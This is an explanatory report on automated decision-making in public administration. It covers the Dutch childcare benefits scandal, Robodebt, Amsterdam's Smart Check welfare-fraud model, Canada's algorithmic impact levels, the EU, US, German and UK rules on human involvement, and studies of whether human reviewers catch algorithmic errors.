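Since November 2025, human assessors in Australia's aged care system have collected information about older people's needs, and a compulsory tool has then determined each person's level of funding. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that some people who asked for reassessment because their health had worsened received a lower classification, which assessors could not override. The department has received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported.

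Parliament has also moved towards more automation in disability support with a 2026 bill that, according to iTnews, would let computer systems make decisions involving discretion or evaluation. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that it would make automated decisions harder to review. Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, reports that the bill passed in August amid denials about automation. Software that exercises discretion over care would go further than Robodebt, whose calculation left no room for judgement.

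### What Dutch officials had in front of them

In the Netherlands, officials did examine individual cases. The tax authority, which administers childcare benefits, used a model to select applications that might contain mistakes. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model learned from past correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether a parent had a second nationality. Officials then scrutinised the applications with the highest risk label, according to a blog post in the AI Incident Database.

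A high-risk label alone gives an official a reason to suspect the parent but doesn't identify a mistake or a particular document to check. According to the blog post, officials hastily marked some claims by parents with two nationalities as fraudulent. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Other researchers have tested for this bias in experiments with officials. But even a careful official who ignored the label could have done great harm, because of the repayment rule.

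According to DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), the Dutch tax authority stopped thousands of parents' benefits between 2004 and 2019 and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes over very small mistakes. Suppose a mother receives €12,000 in childcare benefit, including €300 too much because of an error on her form. A careless official might overlook the error, but a careful one would find it and demand the full €12,000. Under such a rule, closer human scrutiny makes more families repay their entire benefit.

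An official who reviews one file at a time also cannot see whether the model selects some groups more often than others. Suppose 1,000 parents have a second nationality, 1,000 do not, and one claim in ten in each group contains a small mistake. If the model sends officials 200 claims from the first group and 50 from the second, they will find 20 mistakes in the first and five in the second. Each finding is correct, yet parents with a second nationality are four times as likely to face repayment. If the model is then trained on these results, with every unchecked claim labelled correct, the risk scores of parents with a second nationality will rise further.

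### What the Dutch inquiries and the regulator found

The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully processed data on dual nationality, used nationality as an indicator in its risk model and selected people for checks by nationality (summarised by BTW Media). It fined the tax authority €2.75 million (IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). The findings concern how the tax authority used the data and do not establish that every official decided every case by nationality.

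The regulator also condemned a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which was separate from the model. It held 270,000 names, including children's, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office black list flouted privacy rules for seven years, says watchdog* (2021). An official who found a parent's name on the list could easily have mistaken an earlier suspicion for independent evidence.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had contributed to the injustice (DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020)), and the government resigned the following month. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, criticised the highest administrative court for failing to recognise how disproportionate it was to demand thousands of euros over a tiny error. An appeal to a court is a strong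 form of human review, but a parent could still lose because the independent judge applied the same rule as the official.

A second inquiry, which examined fraud policy more widely, reported in February 2024 that the government had acted illegally and that members of parliament and the press had whipped up concern about fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Its members wanted to bring the human touch back into dealings with the public. Officials had been handling the files all along, so adding more officials would not have been enough. They also needed permission to respond to a €300 mistake in proportion to its size.

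Correcting the injustice has proved difficult too. By November 2021, some 15,000 people had received €30,000 each, while thousands were waiting for the authority to assess their cases. The newspaper NRC has since reported that at least 20,000 people who were not victims received €30,000 or more, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If this is right, at least €600 million went to the wrong people. Flat payments reach victims sooner than checking every case would, but they also go to people who were not victims. The harm from a wrong decision is harder to reverse when the agency no longer knows which decisions were wrong.

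### Separating automation from the rules

Both scandals combined software, an unjust rule and political pressure. Changing one of these factors at a time in the two examples helps show how much each contributed.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Australian officers average incomes by hand | The woman still gets a false debt of A$5,200, but officers can process far fewer such cases |
| Robodebt's software uses dated pay records | She gets no debt |
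| Dutch officials choose files at random | Nationality no longer affects who comes under scrutiny, but the mother still repays €12,000 if they choose her file |
| The Dutch model stays, but parents repay only the excess | The mother repays €300, but nationality still affects who comes under scrutiny |

In Australia, the unlawful method produced false debts, and automation increased their number. Better software could have fixed the problem without an official's involvement if it had the dates when people earned their income. In the Netherlands, the repayment rule made small mistakes ruinous, and the model influenced which families had to repay. Removing the model would have ended one source of discrimination but left the rule in place.

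Political pressure helps explain why neither government corrected its rule sooner. Australian ministers wanted savings, and Dutch politicians wanted to be tough on fraud. Officials who warned that a debt was false or a demand excessive were working against the purpose of the policy. Neither scandal is therefore a simple comparison of humans and machines, but both show how an agency can harm people with little money when it assumes they are in debt to it.

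### Smart Check and its bias tests

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to improve its screening of welfare applications, in 2019. Caseworkers already read every application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted the model to flag fewer people and be right more often, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

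The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to these characteristics, and left out nationality, gender and age. An investigator still had to examine each flagged application, so the model could not refuse an application, but its scores could determine whose homes investigators inspected.

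Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the test results for the first version. The table converts some of them into numbers per 1,000 applicants.

| | Dutch nationality | Other nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 40% | 33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |

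The second row shows that applicants without Dutch nationality were about 30 per cent more likely to come under wrongful suspicion. The third row shows that flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of them needed investigation. In these data, the share was 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and about 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. When such rates differ, no adjustment can make the groups equal on all of these measures at once. The city chose to equalise the rates of wrongful suspicion in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

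The 60 and 47 per cent figures depend on human judgements. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and acknowledged that the labels were subjective. If investigators had judged foreign applicants more harshly, the model would have learned the same pattern.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the model wrongly flagged more men and foreign nationals. The developers then reweighted the past cases used in training, which removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. In internal tests, the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

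### What happened in the pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the adjusted model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations instead of fewer and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

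The city's own account, on its research platform openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. If they did not, any comparison with the old method relies on an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

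The extra investigations may stem from the training data, in which more than half of the cases counted as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A threshold that suits the training data therefore flags far too many people in practice. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix by raising the threshold, but found the new bias harder to explain.

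Some of that bias could be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. At a rate 22 per cent higher, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 of the women, or 18 more. Chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 25. On these assumptions, the pilot was too small to show whether the model discriminated against women, and the city needed to know that it did not before continuing.

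### The clients' objections and the end of Smart Check

The Participation Council, an advisory group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, heard about the plan in late 2021. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. It objected to the use of age as a sign of risk, to the lack of democratic control and to processing so much personal data when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the pilot would have scored more than 1,500 honest applicants to find about 48 fraudulent ones, though it might also have found applications with honest mistakes, which Smart Check looked for too.

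The city removed age and several other variables but went ahead. The council's main objection was to the selection itself, and having investigators read the scores would not satisfy someone who thinks the city has no right to score her. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, told the journalists that everyone on the council opposed the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, thought fear of another scandal made the council impossible to persuade.

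These 15 people were not a sample of Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, and some represented organisations. Their position is still consistent with the greater reluctance that claimants show in survey experiments. The council could advise the city but could not stop the project.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a biased algorithm. De Koning and others had wanted another year to improve the model. The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

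Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own tests had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, questioned whether this was a solution. The city had promised a report on human bias but postponed it several times. It treated bias as a reason to stop using the software but made no comparable correction for bias among caseworkers. An applicant who needlessly has to let an investigator into her home is no better off because a person chose her. One defence of the double standard is that a model applies the same bias to every applicant, whereas caseworkers may differ from one another.

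### Effects on trust and willingness to claim

Evidence from the people involved suggests that these systems can damage trust, but it does not measure how much. The Royal Commission found that Robodebt made many people feel like criminals. In a doctoral thesis, Kersing (2026) quotes Ceylan, a claimant in the Netherlands, who compares welfare to a trap that leaves people more damaged than when they fell in and wants to see everything the municipality has recorded about her.

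Ceylan was talking about local welfare rather than childcare benefits, and distrust of Dutch welfare offices is much older than either scandal. In 1984, according to the Pulitzer Center, a welfare office cut a single mother's benefits after a neighbour who worked there had secretly watched her home. Marc van Hoof, a lawyer who has represented claimants for decades, says the government and the people distrust each other. If a survey found low trust among Dutch claimants today, researchers could not attribute it to an algorithm without knowing how much claimants trusted welfare offices before it was used.

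Willingness to claim benefits is distinct from trust in the agency. A student who once received a false Robodebt notice might distrust the agency but still apply when she loses her job, because she needs to pay the rent. Another might borrow from her parents instead. Researchers could measure how a notice affects later claims by comparing people who received one with similar people whom the department had not yet reached when the scheme ended, and counting how many in each group later claimed a benefit they were entitled to. An agency's complaint and appeal figures would not capture this effect, since people who never apply have no decision to appeal.

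## Canada's impact levels and other laws that tie human involvement to stakes

After Robodebt, the Australian government began work on a general legal framework for automated decisions. Canada has had one since April 2019, in the form of a binding government policy rather than a statute. Before a federal department uses an automated system to make or support decisions about people, it has to score the system on a questionnaire. If the score is high enough, a human must make the final decision.

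The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* builds on procedural fairness, a principle of Canadian law that requires authorities to give people a fairer process when a decision matters more to their rights and interests. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments, issued the directive.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules also cover software that only helps an officer decide. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026), for example, concerns a tool that summarises veterans' disability claims for the officials who decide them. A veteran could still lose a pension if the tool's summary left out a doctor's letter.

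### From 65 questions to four levels

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk. The table shows how the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* divides the points among them.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, including the people it serves | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
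| Algorithm, including whether anyone can explain its output | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact on people, including how long it lasts and whether it is reversible | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data, including personal information | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of these points deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

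The next table combines the current score ranges with the definitions and duties in the 2023 text of the directive.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Duration | Reversible and brief | Likely reversible and short-term | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
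| Who may make the final decision | The system | The system | A human | A human |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual reasons for each refusal | Individual reasons for each refusal | Individual reasons for each refusal |
| Outside experts who review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Who approves its use | No special approval | No special approval | The department's most senior official | Treasury Board |

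The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring. The extent of human involvement still depends on the impact level.

The draft amendments in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the requirement for a human decision at Levels III and IV. They also specified that humans should review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. At Levels I and II, the system could still decide alone, but staff would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system.

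The four levels therefore set only two rules for human involvement. A system that scores 50 per cent may refuse an application without an official's involvement, but one that scores 51 per cent may not. At every level, the department must tell people how they can challenge a decision, though the 2023 text covers only existing routes and does not create a new right of appeal.

### Employment insurance and reporting to the border agency

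One published Level I assessment covers a machine-learning system for employment insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. The system scored 30 points, or 18 per cent of the current maximum. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the agency reordered its work to put active claims first. If a claimant asks about her file, an officer goes ahead with the recalculation.

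For a claimant whose recalculation is far down the queue, this works much like human review on request. If the recalculation would add C$40 a week to her benefit, she may go without that money until she asks. The low score may still be reasonable, because deciding the order of the work is less serious than deciding who receives the benefit. But the safeguard depends on claimants knowing there is something to ask about.

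A mistake could do more harm in ReportIn, a smartphone app from the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA). People who must report regularly to the agency can use it instead of going to an office. The app checks their faces and locations. If the app failed to recognise a woman who had reported on time, the agency might think she had broken her conditions and detain her.

According to CBSA's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2024), trained staff review every report. This resembles the human involvement the directive requires at Levels III and IV, and it seems appropriate for a decision that could take away someone's liberty. But the questionnaire does not guarantee that every system with stakes this high will reach those levels.

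### How a high-stakes system can stay at Level II

The level depends on the total score, and the questions about impact and the type of decision account for only 60 of the 169 points. A department that received all 60 but no other points would score 36 per cent, well within Level II. A department could also score 64 per cent, which is Level III, without any of those 60 points. Both cases are extreme, since a system that affects people's lives will usually also use personal data, but they show that the score combines stakes, privacy risk and technical risk.

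The deduction for safeguards can matter more in practice. Suppose a department plans to let software stop disability pensions. The system scores 54 points for impact and the type of decision and 36 for everything else. The total of 90 is 53 per cent of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III. If the department has good enough safeguards, the score falls to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent, and the system drops to Level II. The software could then stop a pension without an official's involvement, even though wrongly losing the pension would harm the pensioner just as much.

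Good data and regular audits can partly replace an official who corrects mistakes, but not one who listens to a pensioner before the department takes away her income.

Uncertainty can also lower the score, because the Treasury Board tells departments in its guidance to choose the lowest-scoring answer to any question they do not know how to answer. A department that bought its system from a secretive supplier could therefore receive a lower score than one that had investigated the same system and found problems. If departments had to choose the highest-scoring answer instead, they would have a reason to find out the correct one.

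Levels from different years are also hard to compare, because the government has changed the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for another employment insurance system put it at Level II with 27 points, fewer than the Level I system received. Level II requires more than 25 per cent of the maximum score, so the maximum must have been below 108 at the time.

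### Visa triage and one-sided automation

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) decides differently when an official is needed. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes "Automated Triage and Positive Eligibility Determinations" for people applying for work permits from inside Canada, including recent graduates. Canada's *Open Government Portal* also lists an assessment of software that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad.

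Under one-sided automation, software may approve an application, but only an officer may refuse it. The software can find a graduate eligible for a work permit within seconds if she finished her course on schedule and sent every document. If she took a term off because her father was ill, the software cannot confirm that she meets the rules, so it passes her application to an officer, who may approve or refuse it. Eligibility is only one part of the decision, since an eligible applicant can still be inadmissible, for example because of a serious crime.

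The main argument for this arrangement is that it lets officers spend their time on the cases in which a mistake would hurt the applicant. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 8,500 of them meet the rules, and officers have 5,000 hours, or 30 minutes for each application. If software approves 6,000 straightforward applications, officers can spend 75 minutes on each of the other 4,000. Those 4,000 include the 2,500 eligible people whom a quick or careless decision could most easily harm.

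Automating only approvals also addresses both reasons for wanting a human involved. Officers have more time to find missing facts, and a person considers every application before it is refused. An applicant who gets her permit within seconds has little reason to want a hearing. According to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, AI lacks nuanced understanding and ethical judgement, but these qualities matter less when an applicant plainly meets every requirement.

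Sorting can still influence the officer. In the example, 85 per cent of all applicants are eligible, but only 62.5 per cent of those who reach an officer are. Officers who see more weak applications may come to expect a reason to refuse, much as the high-risk labels in the Dutch childcare scandal gave officials a reason to suspect parents. To reduce this effect, the department could mix some straightforward applications into the officers' queue without marking them. It would lose some of the time saved, but it could check whether the officers agreed with the software.

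Applicants can lose time even if software never refuses anyone. For example, the software might approve people within a day, while an officer takes ten weeks. If the software cannot read certificates from some countries, applicants from those countries will wait longer and may miss the start of a job. Comparing refusal rates would not reveal this inequality, so the department would also need to compare waiting times.

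The argument works less well for benefits, because a wrong approval can hurt the claimant later. If software wrongly pays a woman £400 a month for a year and the agency then asks for the money back, she owes £4,800 that she has probably spent. For one-sided automation to protect her, the agency would have to bear the cost of its mistakes when claimants have reported honestly. It would also have to count a partial award as a refusal. Otherwise the software could approve her claim at half the correct rate without an official seeing it.

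Approving one person can mean refusing another. On a street with 40 parking spaces, the fortieth automatic permit leaves nothing for the next applicant. An officer would then review her case but have no space left to give her. Automating only approvals therefore suits services in which anyone who meets the conditions is entitled to approval.

Evidence on whether people want this arrangement is indirect. The American hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues tested nearly the opposite, in which AI rejected some job seekers and a human decided among the rest. Respondents liked it almost as much as having a human decide with AI suggestions. They may have cared more about having a human somewhere in the process than about who rejected people, or they may have expected to pass the screening.

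The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says in draft guidance on recruitment that meaningful human involvement must cover every candidate, not just those with high scores. An employer who reads only the applications that software recommends therefore does not give the rejected applicants that safeguard.

### What triggers human involvement elsewhere

Under other laws, whether a human should take part depends on the stakes, the discretion involved or a request from the person affected. The table compares these laws with the two Canadian approaches.

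| Rule | What triggers human involvement | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Levels III and IV | A high risk score | Makes the final decision |
| Canadian visa triage | The software cannot approve the application | Approves or refuses it |
| EU AI Act | A use that the law lists as high-risk | Oversees the system and can override it |
| US rules on high-impact AI | A significant effect on rights or safety | Oversees the system and hears appeals where appropriate |
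| Germany's general administrative law | Discretion | Takes part in the decision |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A request after a permitted automated decision | Reviews it |
| UK data protection law after 2025 | A request after a permitted automated decision | Reviews it |

### Stakes in the European Union and the United States

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their purpose. It counts AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it. The authority must assign overseers who understand the system's limits and can disregard its output or stop it. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027.

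A high-risk system could still send out refusals that no official has read, as long as someone competent oversees it. Such oversight is a weaker requirement than Canada's at Level III. The overseer might check 200 of every 10,000 decisions and investigate if many were wrong. A claimant whose refusal was among the other 9,800 would benefit if these checks improved the system, but nobody would have considered her circumstances.

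The Act also leaves out software that follows only rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging formula would probably not count as AI under it, despite the harm the formula did. Canada's directive covers simple rule-based systems too. That better suits a rule about stakes, because a false debt notice does the same harm to the person who receives it whether the software learned the formula or an official wrote it.

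In a May 2026 checklist, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, also calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people's rights is high and accepts lighter arrangements where the risk is lower (EDPS, 2026). It adds that the effect of oversight depends heavily on how an organisation designs it and puts it into practice.

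In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to identify high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test and monitor such systems, provide human oversight, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. The term "principal basis" is open to dispute. A benefits agency might argue that its risk score is only one of five things an official considers, even if officials almost never decide against the score.

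Public opinion gives some support to tying human involvement to stakes. In Waldman and Martin's experiment, an overseer added far more legitimacy to parole decisions than to pothole repairs. But Americans in another study found AI about as acceptable for benefit eligibility as for traffic tickets. If the EU had based its list on ratings like those, it might have left benefits out. Claimants' greater reluctance to let AI decide is a better reason to include benefits, because claimants have more to lose.

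The AI Act's general oversight may not satisfy people, since respondents in the Finnish tax experiment strongly preferred a system that made recommendations to an official over one that decided without an official's check. A survey could test this by asking respondents about an overseer who can stop the system but does not check each case.

### Discretion in Germany

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority fully automate a decision only if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for assessment. Kate Chaney's bill in Australia follows a similar principle.

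The rule protects people whose circumstances do not fit a standard case, but it does not account for how much a person could lose. Software may calculate a pension from a person's dates of employment without any discretion, yet a wrong date could cost the pensioner hundreds of euros a month for life. Deciding whether to let a café put two more tables on the pavement may involve discretion, even though little is at stake. Separate German provisions for tax and social benefits use a more flexible test, based on whether there is reason for an official to handle the individual case.

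People's views on discretion depend on how an official might use it. Most of the Universal Credit claimants in the British survey preferred an official who used discretion to spare someone a sanction. But human involvement added little support when parking permits depended on need.

The German rule is therefore a better fit for decisions in which discretion can prevent hardship than for those in which neighbours compete for a favour. But an authority needs an official if the law requires it to consider individual circumstances, even where discretion is unpopular.

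### Review on request in Europe and the United Kingdom

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed if a country's law permits them and provides suitable safeguards, if they are necessary for a contract, or if the person explicitly consents. The person can usually still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome.

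*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that human review has two roles in data protection law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a safeguard for people subject to solely automated decisions. An authority can therefore avoid the special rules on solely automated decisions by involving an official.

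LOTI and Shoosmiths argue that human review must be timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a token gesture. A benefits officer who had to approve 400 draft refusals in a working day of seven and a half hours, for example, would have less than 70 seconds for each. If her approval counted as human involvement, claimants would lose the protections of Article 22 even though she had barely looked at their files. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection regulator, likewise treats a decision as solely automated if the human intervention is not meaningful.

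The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU and relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act generally allows organisations to make significant decisions automatically if they tell those affected about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance updated in March, sets out the restrictions and safeguards.

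The sensitivity of the data doesn't reliably indicate how much is at stake. A decision on the warehouse worker's sickness benefit uses her medical certificate, so the stricter conditions would apply. A decision to stop a family's help with rent might use only their income and address. Data protection law would then allow the office to automate the decision under the looser rules, even though the family could become homeless.

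Review on request takes much less work than having an official decide every case. If software makes 50,000 decisions and 2 per cent of the people affected object, officials have 1,000 cases to review. But the people who object may not be those with the strongest grounds. Under one-sided automation, an official would see every refusal before it took effect.

People find an automated system more acceptable when they have a chance to object, as the British permit and American hiring experiments found, but they may still want an official involved from the start.

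### Checking whether departments comply

In Canada, departments score their own systems and publish the results. If they break the rules, the Treasury Board can impose measures allowed by the Financial Administration Act. These measures apply to departments and officials and do not correct a decision to refuse an applicant. The 2023 text of the directive applies only to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, so an older system could make serious decisions without being covered by it.

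By December 2023 the immigration department had published seven assessments, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2023). World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (August 2024) attributed nearly half of all published assessments to that department. These figures suggest that the whole government had published a few dozen at most. The federal register of AI systems has since listed 409 systems. Many of them may make no decisions about individuals, so the difference does not prove that departments broke the rules. An auditor would need to check which of the listed systems required an assessment but did not have one.

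Compliance is also hard to check when an agency keeps poor records. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency examined how the border agency selects air passengers for closer scrutiny, though it did not audit the directive. Its *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)* found that the CBSA's use of passenger data complied with the Customs Act, but that the CBSA did not document its selections well enough for anyone to verify compliance with other restrictions. This problem was worse when officers selected passengers manually. An official's involvement can therefore make a decision harder to audit if she does not record why she chose a passenger.

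The draft amendments of November 2024 would have departments record complaints, unexpected effects and every time a human overrides a system. They would also count a trial as real use if it affects real clients, which would cover a pilot like Amsterdam's. The record of overrides could help show whether officials are following the directive in substance, since people often miss a system's mistakes even when a rule requires them to check.

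The number of overrides means little without an independent check of the final decisions. Suppose a Level III system makes 20,000 recommendations and officials override 12. The system might be excellent, or officials might be approving almost everything unread. If independent reviewers then find errors in 25 of 500 randomly chosen final decisions, officials have probably let through about 1,000 errors and corrected at most 12. The department would still have met the requirement that a human make every decision.

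## Whether human reviewers catch errors

Requiring a human to make the final decision does not protect an applicant if that human misses a wrong recommendation. The EDPS (2025) considers merely adding a human unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. Many people who told pollsters they wanted a human involved probably expected that person to notice mistakes, and researchers can test whether reviewers do.

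### Rules that assume people can supervise software

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and papers about particular systems, and sorted them by how they describe the human's role.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A token human step is enough to avoid the restriction |
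| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive | People often overrule the software in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines the term, and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

Ten of the 14 documents in the second row concern American risk scores for criminal justice and child protection, which Green included because they were controversial. The counts are therefore a better guide to the range of approaches than to how common each is.

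Green argues that human supervisors sometimes trust software too much and sometimes overrule it for bad reasons. Police officers in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often detained defendants who were recommended for release based on a risk score, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Judges may have relevant information that the score leaves out, but that would not easily explain the racial difference.

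The usual remedies do not reliably help reviewers catch errors. In the experiments that Green reviews, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its mistakes. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Green traces these results to a basic difficulty, which is that agencies adopt predictive software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong.

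This difficulty is greatest when nobody can yet know the right answer, as when predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. It matters less for many benefit decisions. An official checking whether a wage record belongs to the right person does not have to predict better than the software, and may be able to find out by calling the employer. Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions, so it may understate how well officials can correct factual mistakes.

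### How oversight can protect a bad system

Green also argues that oversight rules can make it easier to adopt a flawed system. When people worry that a tool is inaccurate, the agency reassures them by promising that a human will have the final say, then puts the tool into use with the same flaws. If it harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

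In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence. If it does change sentences, it may still change them wrongly despite the judge's discretion.

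When an automated system makes an error, the people who use it can be blamed. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the investigators had not chosen to buy it.

Waldman and Martin's experiment makes this argument more plausible, because an overseer added legitimacy although respondents never learned whether the overseer caught any errors.

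Green wants an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the system. He does not propose that governments drop human review.

Other writers accept that oversight often fails but emphasise testing it. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, argues for using human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. An article in The Parliament Magazine, which covers EU politics, points out that human oversight can work and calls for mandatory tests of it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* favours keeping human oversight and continuously assessing whether it works.

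These positions are similar to Green's on evidence but omit his requirement that the public approve. For example, proof that investigators corrected Smart Check's false alarms would not have addressed the concerns of Amsterdam welfare clients who objected to the scoring itself.

There is also some direct evidence that reviewers can catch errors. Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Green acknowledges an evaluation in which staff overrode many of the score's errors.

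### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias by showing people in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that human experts had. The researchers compared how often the two groups followed the prediction.

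They also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the experts | Followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| 605 people | No | Not tested |
| 904 people | No | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or from experts.

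The results for automation bias show that software had no more influence than human experts, but people may rely too much on both. If 60 per cent of reviewers followed a wrong prediction from an algorithm and 60 per cent followed the same prediction from an expert, the test would show no automation bias, even though most of the reviewers had missed the error.

The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more aware of discrimination, which would explain why they did not follow stereotypes. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal, and may not exist in countries without one. But the civil servants also differed from the earlier participants in their work and training, so the experiment cannot show that the scandal changed their behaviour.

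### Reviewers who reject good and bad advice alike

In a study of human oversight by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. Both groups followed the recommendations in about 55 per cent of cases.

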